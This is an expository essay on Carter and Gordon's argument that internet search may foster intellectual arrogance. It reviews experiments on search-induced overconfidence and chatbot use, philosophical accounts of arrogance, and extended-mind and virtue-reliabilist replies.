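# Carter and Gordon on Whether Internet Search Makes People Intellectually Arrogant

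## The question and the experiments behind it

Intellectual arrogance is a vice that involves having a high opinion of one's own intellectual standing and drawing the wrong conclusions from it. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Emma C. Gordon ask whether searching the internet encourages this vice. Their chapter, *Is searching the internet making us intellectually arrogant?* (2020), appears on pages 88 to 103 of *Polarisation, Arrogance, and Dogmatism*, a Routledge collection edited by Alessandra Tanesini and Michael P. Lynch. Carter and Gordon had already made the argument in a November 2017 talk and a blog post the following month.

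The slides for Carter and Gordon's talk *Is Searching the Internet Making us Intellectually Arrogant?* begin with psychological experiments suggesting that people who search online credit themselves with knowledge they can merely look up. People who overrate what they know can easily come to behave arrogantly. Carter and Gordon then object that this diagnosis assumes cognitive internalism, the view that thinking and remembering take place only inside the head. If a phone can be part of someone's memory, some of these apparent mistakes are not mistakes. Finally, they suggest that, on this wider view of the mind, having internet access might make people humbler.

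Carter and Gordon accept the experimental results but dispute the interpretation, so what the experiments found matters a good deal. A critic of the first step could instead contest the data, as the slides acknowledge, or argue that the benefits of searching outweigh the harm to character. The idea behind the experiments comes from research on how people share the work of remembering.

### Sharing the work of remembering

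Transactive memory is a group's division of who remembers what. The members of a couple or an office each keep up their own subjects and otherwise remember only whom to ask. Someone with a broken radiator doesn't need to understand radiators if he knows which friend does. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the theory in the 1980s, and Ward (2013) applied it to the internet in *One with the Cloud*, a Harvard dissertation that Wegner advised. Ward describes a 1985 experiment in which Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel gave a list of trivia to remember to couples who had been dating for at least three months. People who worked with their own partner remembered more than those put in new pairs, and the partners in real couples mostly remembered different items.

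The internet is an unusual member of such a group because it can't be given responsibility for something like the holiday plans, and it provides information only when someone looks for it. But on most factual subjects it holds more information than any friend does, and it is nearly always available. Ward puts most weight on how unobtrusive it is. Asking a friend means finding her, explaining the problem and waiting while she thinks, which reminds the asker that the answer comes from someone else. A search engine returns results in a fraction of a second, often before the searcher has seriously tried to remember.

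Ward adds that people often have a "feeling of knowing" something they cannot recall at the moment, and that this feeling is not very reliable. When the answer appears on the screen, they recognise it and conclude that they knew it all along, even though they might never have produced it without the search.

### Fisher, Goddu and Keil

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published their experiments in 2015 in *Searching for explanations*. As Carter and Gordon present them in the talk, the experiments started from two familiar tendencies. People generally overrate themselves, even on how well they can explain things in areas they know. They also let the internet store more and more information for them and remember only how to find it again. Together, these tendencies might lead people to lose track of how much they rely on the internet.

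Carter and Gordon call the resulting claim, that searching online leads people to mistake information they can access for knowledge in their own heads, the conflation hypothesis. In their blog post *What is Google Doing to Us?* (2017), they mention that anyone with a phone can find out that the first pope after St Peter was Linus. The hypothesis allows that a person may remember getting this answer from her phone. If the hypothesis is right, she still overestimates how much of what she could tell you overall is in her head.

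Two other things could produce the same high self-ratings. One is general overconfidence, since a successful search might leave people pleased with themselves and lead them to rate themselves higher on anything. The other is a correct belief that they have better access to information. After reading about the experiments, a writer for The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, looked up why golf balls have dimples. The search did not make the writer feel like an authority on American food, but it was a reminder that anyone with a phone could quickly look up such things. If the participants meant only this by their ratings, they had not mistaken information they could look up for knowledge of their own.

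The basic experiment has two phases. In the first, participants get a question such as how a zipper works and search online for the explanation, while a comparison group does not search. In the second, participants rate how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics, without having to answer them. These ratings are the only measurement, and they capture self-assessed knowledge, meaning how well people say they could explain something rather than how well they do. The change of topic makes the design clever. Participants who had read about zippers would be right to rate themselves higher on zippers, but a higher rating on the new topics cannot reflect anything they just learned.

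In the blog post, Carter and Gordon summarise the first six of the nine experiments. In the first two, searching for explanations raised people's ratings of their ability to answer questions on an unrelated topic. The effect remained in the third, which controlled for time, content and features of the search process. The next three counted against two other explanations, general overconfidence and the possibility that searchers merely had a different understanding of what "internal" knowledge includes. Carter and Gordon say in the talk that the follow-up studies also indicate that participants really did think they had more knowledge as individuals, rather than just access to more.

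The rest of the experiments varied the search itself. The effect appeared with both popular and less popular search engines, when the search engine produced no relevant answers, and even when it produced no answers at all. The last result is the strangest, because a person whose search returns nothing has just seen a limit of her access, yet she still rates herself higher. Fisher and colleagues concluded that the illusion comes from the act of searching, regardless of what the search turns up.

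Ratings of this kind can't be checked against a right answer. The experiments show that searching raises people's ratings for a bad reason, which is worrying in itself, but a gap between two groups doesn't show which group's ratings were more accurate. People already rate their own explanations generously, so a further rise probably makes the ratings less accurate, though showing that would require testing what people know.

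### Quizzes with and without Google

Adrian Ward, by then at the University of Texas at Austin, came closer to such a test. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reported eight experiments with 1,917 participants. Typically, participants answered ten general knowledge questions, either unaided or with Google, and then filled in a questionnaire on "cognitive self-esteem", Ward's term for how people regard their own ability to think, remember and find information. *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) quotes items such as "I am smart" and "I have a better memory than most people". People who had used Google were more confident in their ability to find information, which is reasonable, but also in their memories.

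In other experiments, Ward asked participants to predict their score on a second quiz, which they would take without outside help. The Google users predicted higher scores. Sanchez (2022) recounts in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* that they did no better on the quiz than the people who had not used Google.

Ward then tried to eliminate the effect. In one experiment, reported in the dissertation with 135 participants, some people had to write down their own answer before they consulted Google. They rated their own minds less highly than ordinary Google users did (p = .012, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about once in eighty tries if the two conditions were really the same). They also predicted lower scores on the next quiz. On both measures they resembled people who had not used Google. On the part of the questionnaire about finding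 information, they did not differ significantly from either the Google users or the no-Google group, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if writing an answer down reminds people what they do not know without reducing their justified confidence that they can look it up.

Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Ward's business school, describes another experiment, which used a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. People who used it were no more confident in their own knowledge than people without Google, and they did not predict higher scores. Ward's explanation is that ordinary Google is so fast that people have no chance to notice what they do and do not know. With easy questions, Google made no difference to how people saw themselves, and with hard ones it affected only their predictions.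 The full effect appeared for questions of medium difficulty, where it is hardest to tell whether people would have got the answer anyway.

Ward's final experiment found the most literal case of conflation. Participants answered 50 questions, some using Google and others following a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. Later they saw 70 questions, 20 of them new, and said for each whether they had answered it from their own knowledge, answered it from the internet or not seen it before. The Google users were more likely than the Wikipedia users to say they had answered from their own knowledge when they had used the internet. This error is stronger than the conflation hypothesis requires, because these people had lost track of where particular answers came from.

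Ward's design has a weakness that Fisher's does not. Google users get more questions right, and doing well on a quiz may make anyone feel clever. To test this, Ward told some participants who had worked without Google that they had got eight out of ten. In the dissertation, with 155 participants, the false score raised their predictions to the level of the Google users' but did not raise their opinion of their own minds. Ward took this as a sign that there is something special about connecting to the internet. In the published experiment, however, people who believed the false score were just as confident in their memory as the Google users, by Sanchez's account. If so, believing that one did well is enough to raise confidence, and the idea that minds merge with the internet may not be needed to explain the data. The Google users are still peculiar in that they took credit for a score they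 owed to Google.

The comparison group raises a separate doubt. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people rated their own knowledge, intelligence and memory lower after taking a hard general knowledge test. Ward's unaided participants had also just taken a quiz, so some of the gap between them and the Google users may reflect a drop in their confidence rather than a rise in the Google users' confidence. The equal scores on the second quiz do not settle this, because they show only that the two groups' predictions should have matched.

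### Does the searching cause it?

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) avoids that problem. Across four experiments, the comparison group read the same explanations that the searchers found, so nobody had to struggle through a quiz. The searchers still rated their ability to explain things higher. This replicates Fisher's basic effect with a different team.

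Eliseev and Marsh also looked for the cause, and ruled out pictures on web pages. In the last experiment, some participants did not search. They saw a list of hits, with the short previews that a search engine puts under each link, and then read the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the preview makes the text feel familiar when people read it. They compare this to an old example from the psychologist Edward Titchener, in which someone glances at something and later has a false sense of having known it.

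That diagnosis differs from Fisher's. Eliseev (2022), in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, goes further and finds that searching can lower confidence as well as raise it. Confidence rose when features of the search made things feel easy and fell when the search felt hard, as in experiments where people looked up translations or solved word-search puzzles. On this account, the cues people meet while searching change their confidence, rather than the act of searching itself.

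The account does not easily explain Fisher's findings on fruitless searches, because a search that returns nothing offers no preview and can hardly feel easy. Flanagin and Lew (2023) give some support to both sides, reporting qualified evidence that ease of processing raises people's judgements of their own minds, and also that actively searching is an important factor in the confusion. The confusion may well have more than one cause.

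The explanation matters for Carter and Gordon because the word "conflation" implies that people have two stores of information, one inside the head and one outside, and mistake the contents of the second for the contents of the first. Someone who finds a text easy because she glimpsed a preview of it has misjudged how well she understands it, but she hasn't mistaken information on her phone for information in her head. Her misjudgment would be an error even if phones can be parts of minds. In two studies, Lew and Flanagin (2024) found that a web search raised people's belief in their ability to *find* information by strengthening their feeling of knowing. That belief may be quite accurate. But a stronger feeling of knowing also went with a higher opinion of one's memory and future performance, so the accurate belief may be hard to separate from the doubtful one in practice.

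None of this extra confidence seems to come from extra learning. Eliseev found that searching brought no benefit to learning, and did some harm when it interfered with absorbing the material. The education site MindShift describes an experiment in which people who looked up a text online learned less from it than people who were given it directly.

### Chatbots

A chatbot supplies a finished answer in fluent prose instead of a list of links, so on either Ward's account or Eliseev and Marsh's, one might expect it to inflate people's estimates of their own knowledge at least as much as Google does. But in *Mind or Machine?*, which reports the experiment closest to Ward's, people who found information through a conversational digital agent did not end up with higher cognitive self-esteem, and an agent with more human features may even have lowered it. One explanation, from the theory of transactive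 memory, is that talking to something that resembles another person is a bit like asking a friend, so people recognize the answer as somebody else's. The paper draws on research about assistants such as Siri, though, and it is unclear how far the result applies to a chatbot that writes an essay in a text box.

Experiments with chatbots built on large language models mostly measure something different from Fisher's. Fisher's participants rated how well they could explain topics they had not looked up. The chatbot studies tend to measure how confident people feel about the material they used the chatbot for. Someone can be overconfident about that material and still judge accurately what she knows about everything else.

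A small randomised trial with medical students, *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, is an example of this. Students felt more confident about applying information when they had the chatbot, but their test performance did not improve significantly. How a chatbot answers also seems to matter. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built a system that students could interact with in three ways. One of them, "future-self explanations", brought students' perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding but required more mental effort. Another, which gave guided hints, produced the largest learning gains.

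Predictions of a later test are closer to what Ward measured, and they show little sign of overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised with or without AI and predicted their scores on a final test. Every group predicted too low on average, where the largest possible error was six points. People without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted, and people with an ordinary AI assistant scored 0.53 points higher. For three other AI groups, which also received feedback, rewards for effort or both, the gap was between 0.55 and 0.68 points. The groups with AI underestimated themselves slightly less than the group without it, as the conflation hypothesis would predict, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .219).

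*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an even smaller difference. Students in the AI group expected to get 37.2 per cent of a test right, and students in the control group expected 37.8 per cent. The actual average was 51.2 per cent. The groups did differ in how much they expected AI to help. Control students thought it would add 25.5 percentage points to their own score, while students in the AI group, most of whom had used it by then, expected a gain of 3.0 points. The measured effect was 3.9 points.

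## From overestimating one's knowledge to arrogance

Suppose Fisher and colleagues are right, and a woman who has spent ten minutes reading online about her father's blood pressure tablets now believes she knows more than she does. That mistake alone does not make her arrogant. Carter and Gordon say in the talk that if the conflation hypothesis is true, it follows trivially that people who search overestimate their knowledge. It does not follow that those people are more arrogant, because arrogance involves more than overestimating oneself and may not require it at all. Carter and Gordon therefore propose an indirect link, in which a tendency to overestimate one's knowledge can help arrogance develop.

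A person can be arrogant without overestimating their abilities. Roberts and Wood (2007), in *Intellectual Virtues*, discuss Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary, who surpassed nearly everyone around him in learning and musicianship and seems to have known it. Knowing this did not make him arrogant, but he would have been arrogant if he had concluded that he could treat other people with contempt, even though his opinion of his talents was accurate.

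People can also overrate themselves without being arrogant. Callahan (2025), in *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded*, imagines a gambler named Jim who is convinced that the roulette wheel must come up black because it hasn't done so for a long time. Jim won't change his mind when someone explains the fallacy, but this may be because he is drunk or bad at logic, not because he thinks he is important.

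Some researchers use the word "arrogance" more broadly. Neuroscience News' *Research worth 'bragging' about* describes a classification in which an inflated opinion of one's abilities counts as "individual arrogance". On that definition, Carter and Gordon would hardly need to argue that overestimating one's knowledge is arrogant. But these researchers also think that everyone seems to be arrogant to some degree, so it would be less alarming to learn that Google makes people arrogant in this sense. Carter and Gordon are worried about arrogance as a vice, and they draw on three narrower accounts of it.

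### Three accounts of the vice

They take what they call the entitlement model from Roberts and Wood, who define arrogance as a disposition to "infer" an illicit entitlement from a supposed superiority, and to think, act and feel accordingly. One of Roberts and Wood's examples is a college president with two doctorates who believes he can correct the professors in every department. His doctorates are real, but he is arrogant in claiming that authority because of them. Roberts and Wood put "infer" in quotation marks because an arrogant person doesn't have to reason in steps, or even notice what he is assuming. The daughter would be arrogant on this account if she felt that her reading entitled her to overrule the doctor.

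Whether the claim is arrogant also depends on how she takes correction. Roberts and Wood imagine that Schweitzer, unaware of another medical mission nearby, wrongly thinks he is the best doctor in the region and claims some scarce equipment on that basis. If he gives up the claim easily when corrected, he was mistaken rather than arrogant. Similarly, a daughter who demands a different prescription but drops the demand when the doctor explains the choice has probably just made a mistake.

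Tiberius and Walker (1998) propose the interpersonal model in *Arrogance*. On this model, an arrogant person starts with a high opinion of his talents, which may be accurate, and concludes that he is a better specimen of humanity than most. He then treats other people as inferiors who have nothing to offer him. Their example is Henry Kissinger as a young Harvard professor, who made students call weeks ahead for a fifteen-minute appointment and then kept them waiting for hours. They contrast him with the tennis player Martina Hingis, who wondered aloud what was left in her game to improve but made friends with the players she beat. They say she may have been annoyingly self-confident but does not seem to have been arrogant.

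Carter and Gordon narrow the account to intellectual superiority. The daughter would fit it if she decided she was cleverer than her brother, who hadn't looked anything up, and stopped listening to him about their father's care. The entitlement model leaves open whether the privileges a person claims concern other people, but the interpersonal model requires looking down on others.

Carter and Gordon draw on Tanesini's *Calm Down Dear* (2016) for the self-delusion model. Tanesini describes someone so self-confident that he takes the "mine-ness" of a thought to guarantee its truth. She compares him to a cricket umpire who insists that a player was out because he said so. The umpire may only mean that he answers to nobody for the call. But if he means that the call must be correct because he made it, he is deluded. In ordinary conversation nobody has an umpire's authority, yet some people expect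 others to take their word while refusing to be accountable for it.

The daughter would be arrogant in this sense if she decided that the tablets were giving her father headaches and felt that her certainty settled the matter. She would not need to look down on anyone. Tanesini mentions a scientist who works alone and cannot accept that he has made a mistake, and uses a separate word, "haughtiness", for disdain towards other people. Carter and Gordon's label is slightly misleading, because in Tanesini's paper the refusal to be accountable comes first and tends to produce self-delusion.

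### The man who owned the poems

In their blog post, Carter and Gordon illustrate the danger with Seneca's story of Calvisius Sabinus, who relied on expensive slaves to memorise and recite epic poetry. Sabinus did not know a verse himself, but because he owned the slaves who did, he thought he should get the applause and be regarded as cultured. Carter and Gordon use him as an extreme case of a skewed self-opinion, and he strikes them as intellectually arrogant as well as deluded. They don't think people with phones are as extreme as he was, but they worry that people who constantly look up quick facts may end up claiming more knowledge than they have a right to, and that this could affect their character too.

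Sabinus fits the entitlement model well, because he thinks owning something entitles him to praise. He is a poor example of the conflation hypothesis, though. In Carter and Gordon's retelling, he knows that the poems are in the slaves' heads but is mistaken about who deserves the credit. (The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who drew their attention to the story, argues that Sabinus got something right about credit.) Someone could make the same mistake with a phone while remembering exactly which answers came from it. A search engine that constantly reminded people where their answers came from might therefore prevent conflation without correcting this mistake.

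### The argument and its weak points

Put as a series of steps, Carter and Gordon's argument runs as follows:

1. Searching the internet leads people to overestimate how much they themselves know.
2. People who overestimate their knowledge in this way come to think more highly of their own intellectual standing.
3. A high opinion of one's intellectual standing is an enabling condition of arrogance on all three accounts.
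4. So searching the internet is conducive to intellectual arrogance.

Carter and Gordon use a "high" opinion to mean something like thinking that one is above average or deserves intellectual praise. On the entitlement and interpersonal models, the arrogant person draws her bad conclusions from this opinion. On the self-delusion model, the opinion underlies how she judges her own beliefs.

The experiments support the claim that searching raises people's estimates of their knowledge, whatever the exact cause. It is less clear that this amounts to a higher opinion of themselves. A participant who rates her ability to explain a scientific topic more highly has not said that she is cleverer than other people. Tanesini suggests a possible connection, because she finds it plausible that people's intellectual worth depends partly on how much knowledge they have and how good it is. If so, someone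 who raises her estimate of her own knowledge should also think she ranks higher, unless she raises her estimate of everyone else's as well.

The Google users' higher scores on Ward's questionnaire are more direct evidence, because the questionnaire asked people about their own minds. But they filled it in soon after a quiz, and arrogance is a lasting trait. For searching to make people arrogant, these rises in self-assessment would have to accumulate over years, or at least recur often enough to have the same effect, and a single session can't show whether they do.

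Accounts of arrogance differ on whether it requires a high opinion of oneself. Tiberius and Walker cannot imagine an arrogant person with a low or moderate opinion of his own talents. Roberts and Wood allow that some people act arrogantly to bolster a low opinion of themselves, though even these people rely on the idea that being superior would justify their behaviour.

Tanesini's work fits the premise least well. In *Calm Down Dear*, she already holds that arrogance depends on how and why people care about their abilities, rather than on how highly they rate them. In *Intellectual arrogance*, Tanesini (2023) goes further and argues that people can be arrogant without believing they are superior. Some arrogant people sincerely deny that they are superior and sometimes doubt their abilities, but still act in superior ways. She traces arrogance to a defensive need to feel good about oneself.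 She cites studies in which people with high but defensive self-esteem tended to boast and get angry, and responded to negative feedback by disparaging the views of outsiders.

If Tanesini is right, the important question is whether searching makes people defensive. Perhaps it does, since confidence that depends on a phone may be easy to shake. But people can think well of their memory without needing to protect that opinion, and the experiments on searching measured only how well people thought of their memory.

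Roe's doctoral thesis, *Arrogance* (2023), offers Carter and Gordon some help here. Roe defines arrogance as unduly assuming that one has licence to do something, and argues that it can involve feeling similar to other people as well as superior to them. The daughter might have a modest opinion of her own mind and still assume that ten minutes of reading makes her the doctor's equal. Her case is probably closer than the college president's to what people fear from Google. It also requires a much smaller error, because she only has to overestimate herself on one subject.

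Even if a high opinion of oneself is an enabling condition for arrogance, giving more people that opinion need not make many more of them arrogant. Suppose that forty people in a hundred think highly of their own minds, and that ten of those forty are arrogant. If searching gives another twenty people a high opinion of themselves, we should expect five more arrogant people only if those twenty are as likely as the original forty to draw the wrong conclusions.

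There is some reason to think they are less likely to. Callahan holds that arrogance involves having a higher opinion of oneself than one's evidence supports, and that a person can respond innocently to misleading evidence about her own merits. Someone who sees an answer on the screen and feels that she knew it all along may be doing that. And since people generally overrate themselves, many of those inclined to arrogance may already have had a high enough opinion of themselves to be arrogant before they used a search engine.

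Callahan also describes a case where arrogance shapes the search. Sam has believed since childhood that fluoride is good for teeth. Then she follows some clickbait to obscure Reddit threads and comes away believing that the government promotes fluoride for a sinister purpose. She readily trusts her own take, and she likes that the new belief marks her as special. Callahan compares her with another Sam, who learned the same conspiracy theory as a child and just drinks filtered water. The second Sam is equally stubborn but seems less arrogant.

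In Callahan's view, the first Sam abandons her old belief so readily because she is arrogant. If many people are like her, a survey might find that those who do the most "research" online are also the most arrogant, even if searching had no effect on anyone's character.

A good test would therefore assign some people to search online and others not to, and then observe how both groups treat other people, for example whether they dismiss an expert or refuse to accept a correction. Fisher's and Ward's experiments did not measure this, and no published experiment seems to have measured arrogant behaviour after an online search. Existing questionnaires would be a poor substitute. Callahan points out that psychologists' scales for intellectual humility concentrate on willingness to revise one's beliefs, with items such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". Sam, who gave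 up a lifelong belief at once, might score as quite humble on such scales.

Roberts and Wood's point about correction suggests a simpler experiment, in which researchers would tell searchers that the answers came from Google and see whether the searchers then lowered their opinion of themselves. Ward's experiment with written answers hints that people would easily give up the illusion, although writing an answer first prevented the illusion from forming rather than correcting it afterwards.

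Longer-term evidence is no clearer. Michael Lynch, who edited the collection with Tanesini, has called arrogance the "defining trait of the age" and partly blames easy access to online information that seems to confirm what people already believe. Roe doubts that arrogance is an especially modern problem and points to its long history among powerful people and dominant social groups.

### What would follow for search and for schools

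Carter and Gordon think that if the argument held, and if a person's intellectual worth depends partly on her character as well as on what she knows, there would be some reason to curtail online searching or modify how it works. They call this reason defeasible, meaning that other considerations could defeat it. Their slides do not propose a particular change, but Ward's experiments suggest two. One is to slow down search results, as in his delayed version of Google, though few people would put up with that. The other is to prompt people to guess the answer first, which would be easier to live with.

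Carter and Gordon also see a problem for education. If schools should develop pupils' intellectual character, a tool that encourages a vice works against that aim even when its answers are correct. Arrogance would be an especially troublesome vice because arrogant people, as Tiberius and Walker observe, have trouble acquiring information from others, so they would also have trouble learning from others that they are arrogant. A teacher could at least borrow Ward's idea of having pupils write down what they think before they search.

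Carter and Gordon set aside the two replies mentioned earlier. A critic could contest the data, starting with the doubts about Ward's comparison group. Appealing to the benefits of searching is plausible in the case of someone who couldn't otherwise find out what her father's tablets do, but it means conceding that searching harms character. Carter and Gordon instead ask whether the information on a person's phone is really outside her mind.

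## Whether information online can be one's own knowledge

Calling the searchers' mistake "conflation" assumes that information on a phone or a website cannot already be a person's own knowledge. Carter and Gordon trace this assumption to cognitive internalism, the view, defended by the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, that thinking and remembering happen only inside the head. On this view, someone who can find a fact online but has not stored it in her brain knows, at best, how to find it, however quickly she can do so. Carter and Gordon argue that without internalism, it is an open question whether Fisher's participants were confusing anything.

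### Inga, Otto and the notebook

The rival view is extended cognition, which holds that notebooks, phones and other outside resources can be part of a person's cognitive processes. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended it in *The Extended Mind* (1998) with a story about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

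We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because he uses it just as Inga uses her memory. They rely on what they call the parity principle. Suppose a part of the world does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. Then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

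In their blog post, Carter and Gordon apply this to someone who saves every new piece of information on her phone, looks it up there when she needs it and gradually stops using her biological memory. They see no good reason to deny that her memories are now on the phone. They also mention Orestis Palermos, who bases his argument for extended memory on the feedback loops between brain, body and device.

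Adams and Aizawa object to extended cognition on the grounds that a connection to a thinker does not make something part of the thinking. They illustrate this with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Schwengerer (2020), in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, lists other objections, for example that notebooks fail in different ways from memories, and that memories keep changing while written entries do not. Carter and Gordon find extended cognition plausible but do not try to prove it in the blog post, so their argument is mainly about what would follow if it were true.

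Clark later set out three tests for counting a resource as part of the mind, known as the trust-and-glue conditions:

- The resource is reliably available and the person typically uses it.
- She more or less automatically endorses what she finds there, trusting it about as much as a clear memory.
- She can easily access the information when she needs it.

Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that the person had consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time. Schwengerer explains that they doubted this requirement because subliminal perception or memory tampering might create beliefs the person never consciously endorsed. Clark eventually dropped the requirement, which would have prevented almost everything on the internet from counting as a person's beliefs, since nobody has endorsed more than a tiny part of it.

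### From extended cognition to extended knowledge

Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, its contents may not be knowledge, because they could be false or true only by luck. Carter and Gordon use the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's work on virtue reliabilism to get from extended cognition to extended knowledge. On the version they quote, a person knows something only if her true belief comes from a reliable process that is properly integrated into her cognitive character, so that she deserves a significant part of the credit for getting it right.

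Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp shows what the integration requirement adds. A device in Mr Truetemp's head reliably gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he has no idea that it is there. He does not seem to know the temperature, and according to virtue reliabilism this is because the device is not yet part of his cognitive character. Pritchard thinks that this could change if Truetemp took ownership of the device, for instance by discovering it, checking its readings for a while and then deciding to rely on it. The device is in his head from the start, so its location is not what prevents him from knowing the temperature at first.

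On this account, Otto can know the museum's address if his notebook meets the trust-and-glue conditions and he has taken ownership of it. Carter and Gordon think the same is true of information on our gadgets and on the web, if we use them as responsibly as Otto uses his notebook. They conclude that at least some, and perhaps a significant amount, of the information that Fisher's team counts as outside the participants may be personal knowledge. How much depends on each participant's history with the device, which the studies do not report and which Carter and Gordon expect to vary widely. If a participant does know the information in this way, the argument about arrogance fails at its first step for that participant, who is claiming knowledge that he or she has.

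Carter and Gordon anticipate the objection that such knowledge is not really *personal*. They respond by citing Richard Heersmink's argument that outside information can form part of a person's memory of her own life, and so part of who she is over time. His argument is convincing for a diary or a family photo album, but less so for an article about zippers.

### A participant in Fisher's experiment

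Suppose a participant has just looked up how a zipper works and now has to rate how well she could explain why glaciers move, which she has never looked up. If she has carried a phone for years and looks things up on it whenever she is curious, the internet is reliably available to her and she typically uses it.

It is less clear that the participant can easily access what she needs. She could find a page about glaciers in seconds, just as she could find the name of the second pope. But she can read out the pope's name as soon as she finds it, whereas she would have to read and understand the page to explain glaciers. Catherine Elgin, whom Carter and Gordon cite, holds that understanding is a matter of how a person's commitments fit together and support one another. A page the participant has not read does not yet fit together with anything she thinks.

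The automatic endorsement condition is even harder for her to meet, because she has no answer to endorse. Otto wrote down the museum's address himself after learning it. Even if she is disposed to accept whatever Google shows her, she is more like an Otto whose notebook strangers have filled with entries on subjects he has never thought about. Virtue reliabilism also requires a true belief for knowledge, and it is odd to say that she already believes the correct theory of glaciers.

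Katalin Farkas, whom Carter and Gordon also cite, questions whether knowledge requires belief. Her candidates for knowledge without belief are the kind of cases people use to argue for the extended mind. She also argues that someone can know who, where or why without knowing any particular fact that answers the question. Someone who accepted both ideas might say that the participant knows why glaciers move because she has the answer at her disposal.

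Even then, searching for zippers did not give her any new access to information about glaciers. The people who didn't search presumably had phones too, so if the internet's information about glaciers was part of her knowledge, it was also part of theirs. On the extended-knowledge reading, then, the gap cannot be explained by the searchers knowing more, and the comparison group must have been too modest. Carter and Gordon could say that searching reminds people of how much information they have available, as leafing through the notebook might remind Otto of how many addresses he knows. Fisher's data do not rule this out, since nobody tested what either group knew. But ratings also rose after searches that returned nothing, and a failed search seems unlikely to remind people of how much they can find.

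Another difficulty is that Fisher's team ruled out a different understanding of "internal" knowledge as the explanation. The searchers therefore seem to have thought that the extra knowledge was in their heads. They were not rating their phones along with their brains, as someone who accepted extended cognition might.

Carter and Gordon's best reply is probably to concede that the searchers were wrong about where their knowledge was, but deny that they were wrong about how much they had. Inga can know the museum's address without knowing which part of her brain stores it. A mistake about location also doesn't seem arrogant, since arrogance is thinking too highly of oneself, and the searchers would only be overestimating how much their brains store.

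This reply does not work for Ward's Google users, who wrongly expected to beat the other group on a quiz taken without outside help. Even if Google had been part of their memory, the quiz would have removed that part, so they had no more reason to be confident than Otto would have after someone took his notebook. Their predictions should have matched the other group's whether or not the mind can extend to Google. The extended-knowledge reading is most plausible for information that people have saved themselves or look up repeatedly, which was not the main focus of Fisher's or Ward's experiments.

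### Would everyone know too much?

Carter and Gordon could count more of Fisher's participants as knowing what is online by relaxing the conditions, but then too much would count as knowledge. Critics of extended cognition call this cognitive bloat. Sean Allen-Hermanson's example is the Yellow Pages, a printed directory of businesses. A theory of the mind, he argues, should be able to distinguish a real part of someone's memory from a phone book. Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, quote a remark by Palermos that takes the worry further. Once we accept that people have beliefs they are not currently thinking about, he writes, it is a small step to saying that we know the contents of websites before we look them up.

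The trust-and-glue conditions exclude the phone book, because hardly anyone consulted it all day and trusted it like a memory. Many people do treat Google that way, so under these conditions nearly everyone with a phone knows nearly everything. This creates a dilemma for Carter and Gordon, because bringing back the requirement of earlier endorsement would stop the bloat but also exclude every topic that Fisher's participants had never looked up. The searchers would then have overestimated themselves after all.

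The parity principle does not help decide whether information online can be one's own knowledge. Michael Lynch imagines a smartphone shrunk to the size of cells and connected to a person's brain. Someone with this implant might know everything on Wikipedia, or she might just be extremely quick at finding things out. Having the phone in her head does not settle which description is right.

A more moderate view is that the internet supports thinking without being part of it. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, extended cognition and the more cautious embedded cognition disagree on this point, since only extended cognition holds that parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. Heersmink and Sutton, in *Cognition and the Web* (2020), prefer to measure how integrated a person is with an online resource, by factors such as how often she uses it, how much she trusts it,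 how effortless it is to use and how far it is tailored to her. Schwengerer reports that they rate common uses of Google Search as medium to highly integrated.

Heersmink sets no threshold at which a resource becomes part of the mind. If he is right not to set one, a participant's claim to personal knowledge may be neither simply true nor simply false. That would weaken Fisher's diagnosis, but it would not give Carter and Gordon a clear case of knowledge.

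Virtue reliabilism also requires that the person deserve a significant share of the credit, which raises a further problem. Wheeler connects the extended mind to the case of Calvisius Sabinus, who wanted applause for poems that his slaves had learned. If the slaves had been part of Sabinus's memory, his claim would be less absurd than it sounds, but they were people with minds of their own, and they had done the work. A search engine deserves no such credit, but the people who built it and the people who wrote the web page do.

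A person can know something even if she shares the credit for learning it. If she chooses her search terms well and recognises a poor source, she has earned some of that credit. Fisher's participants had not yet chosen search terms or judged sources for the topics they were rating.

### Automatic trust and careful use

Carter and Gordon want extended knowers to endorse information automatically, as the trust-and-glue conditions require, and to use their devices responsibly. Schwengerer argues that these demands conflict on the web. He imagines Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory who constantly looks up historical events on his phone and repeats whatever the first website says. Gotto meets Clark's conditions, but he is a careless thinker. A careful user would compare sources and keep in mind that companies try to push their pages up the search rankings.

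One might object that nobody checks their own memories so carefully, so Gotto shouldn't have to check Google either. Schwengerer replies that outsiders can tamper with the web far more easily than with a brain. Anyone could likewise write the address of a new Greek restaurant in Otto's notebook, and Otto would unsuspectingly go there.

Schwengerer's solution is to give up the idea that a resource is either part of the mind or not. He describes a second museum worker, Sgotto, who reads through the search results and picks the most promising site. Sgotto trusts Google less than Gotto does and takes longer, but he relies on it just as often, and it gives him abilities he would otherwise lack. So the web can still be fairly well integrated into his thinking on Heersmink's scales.

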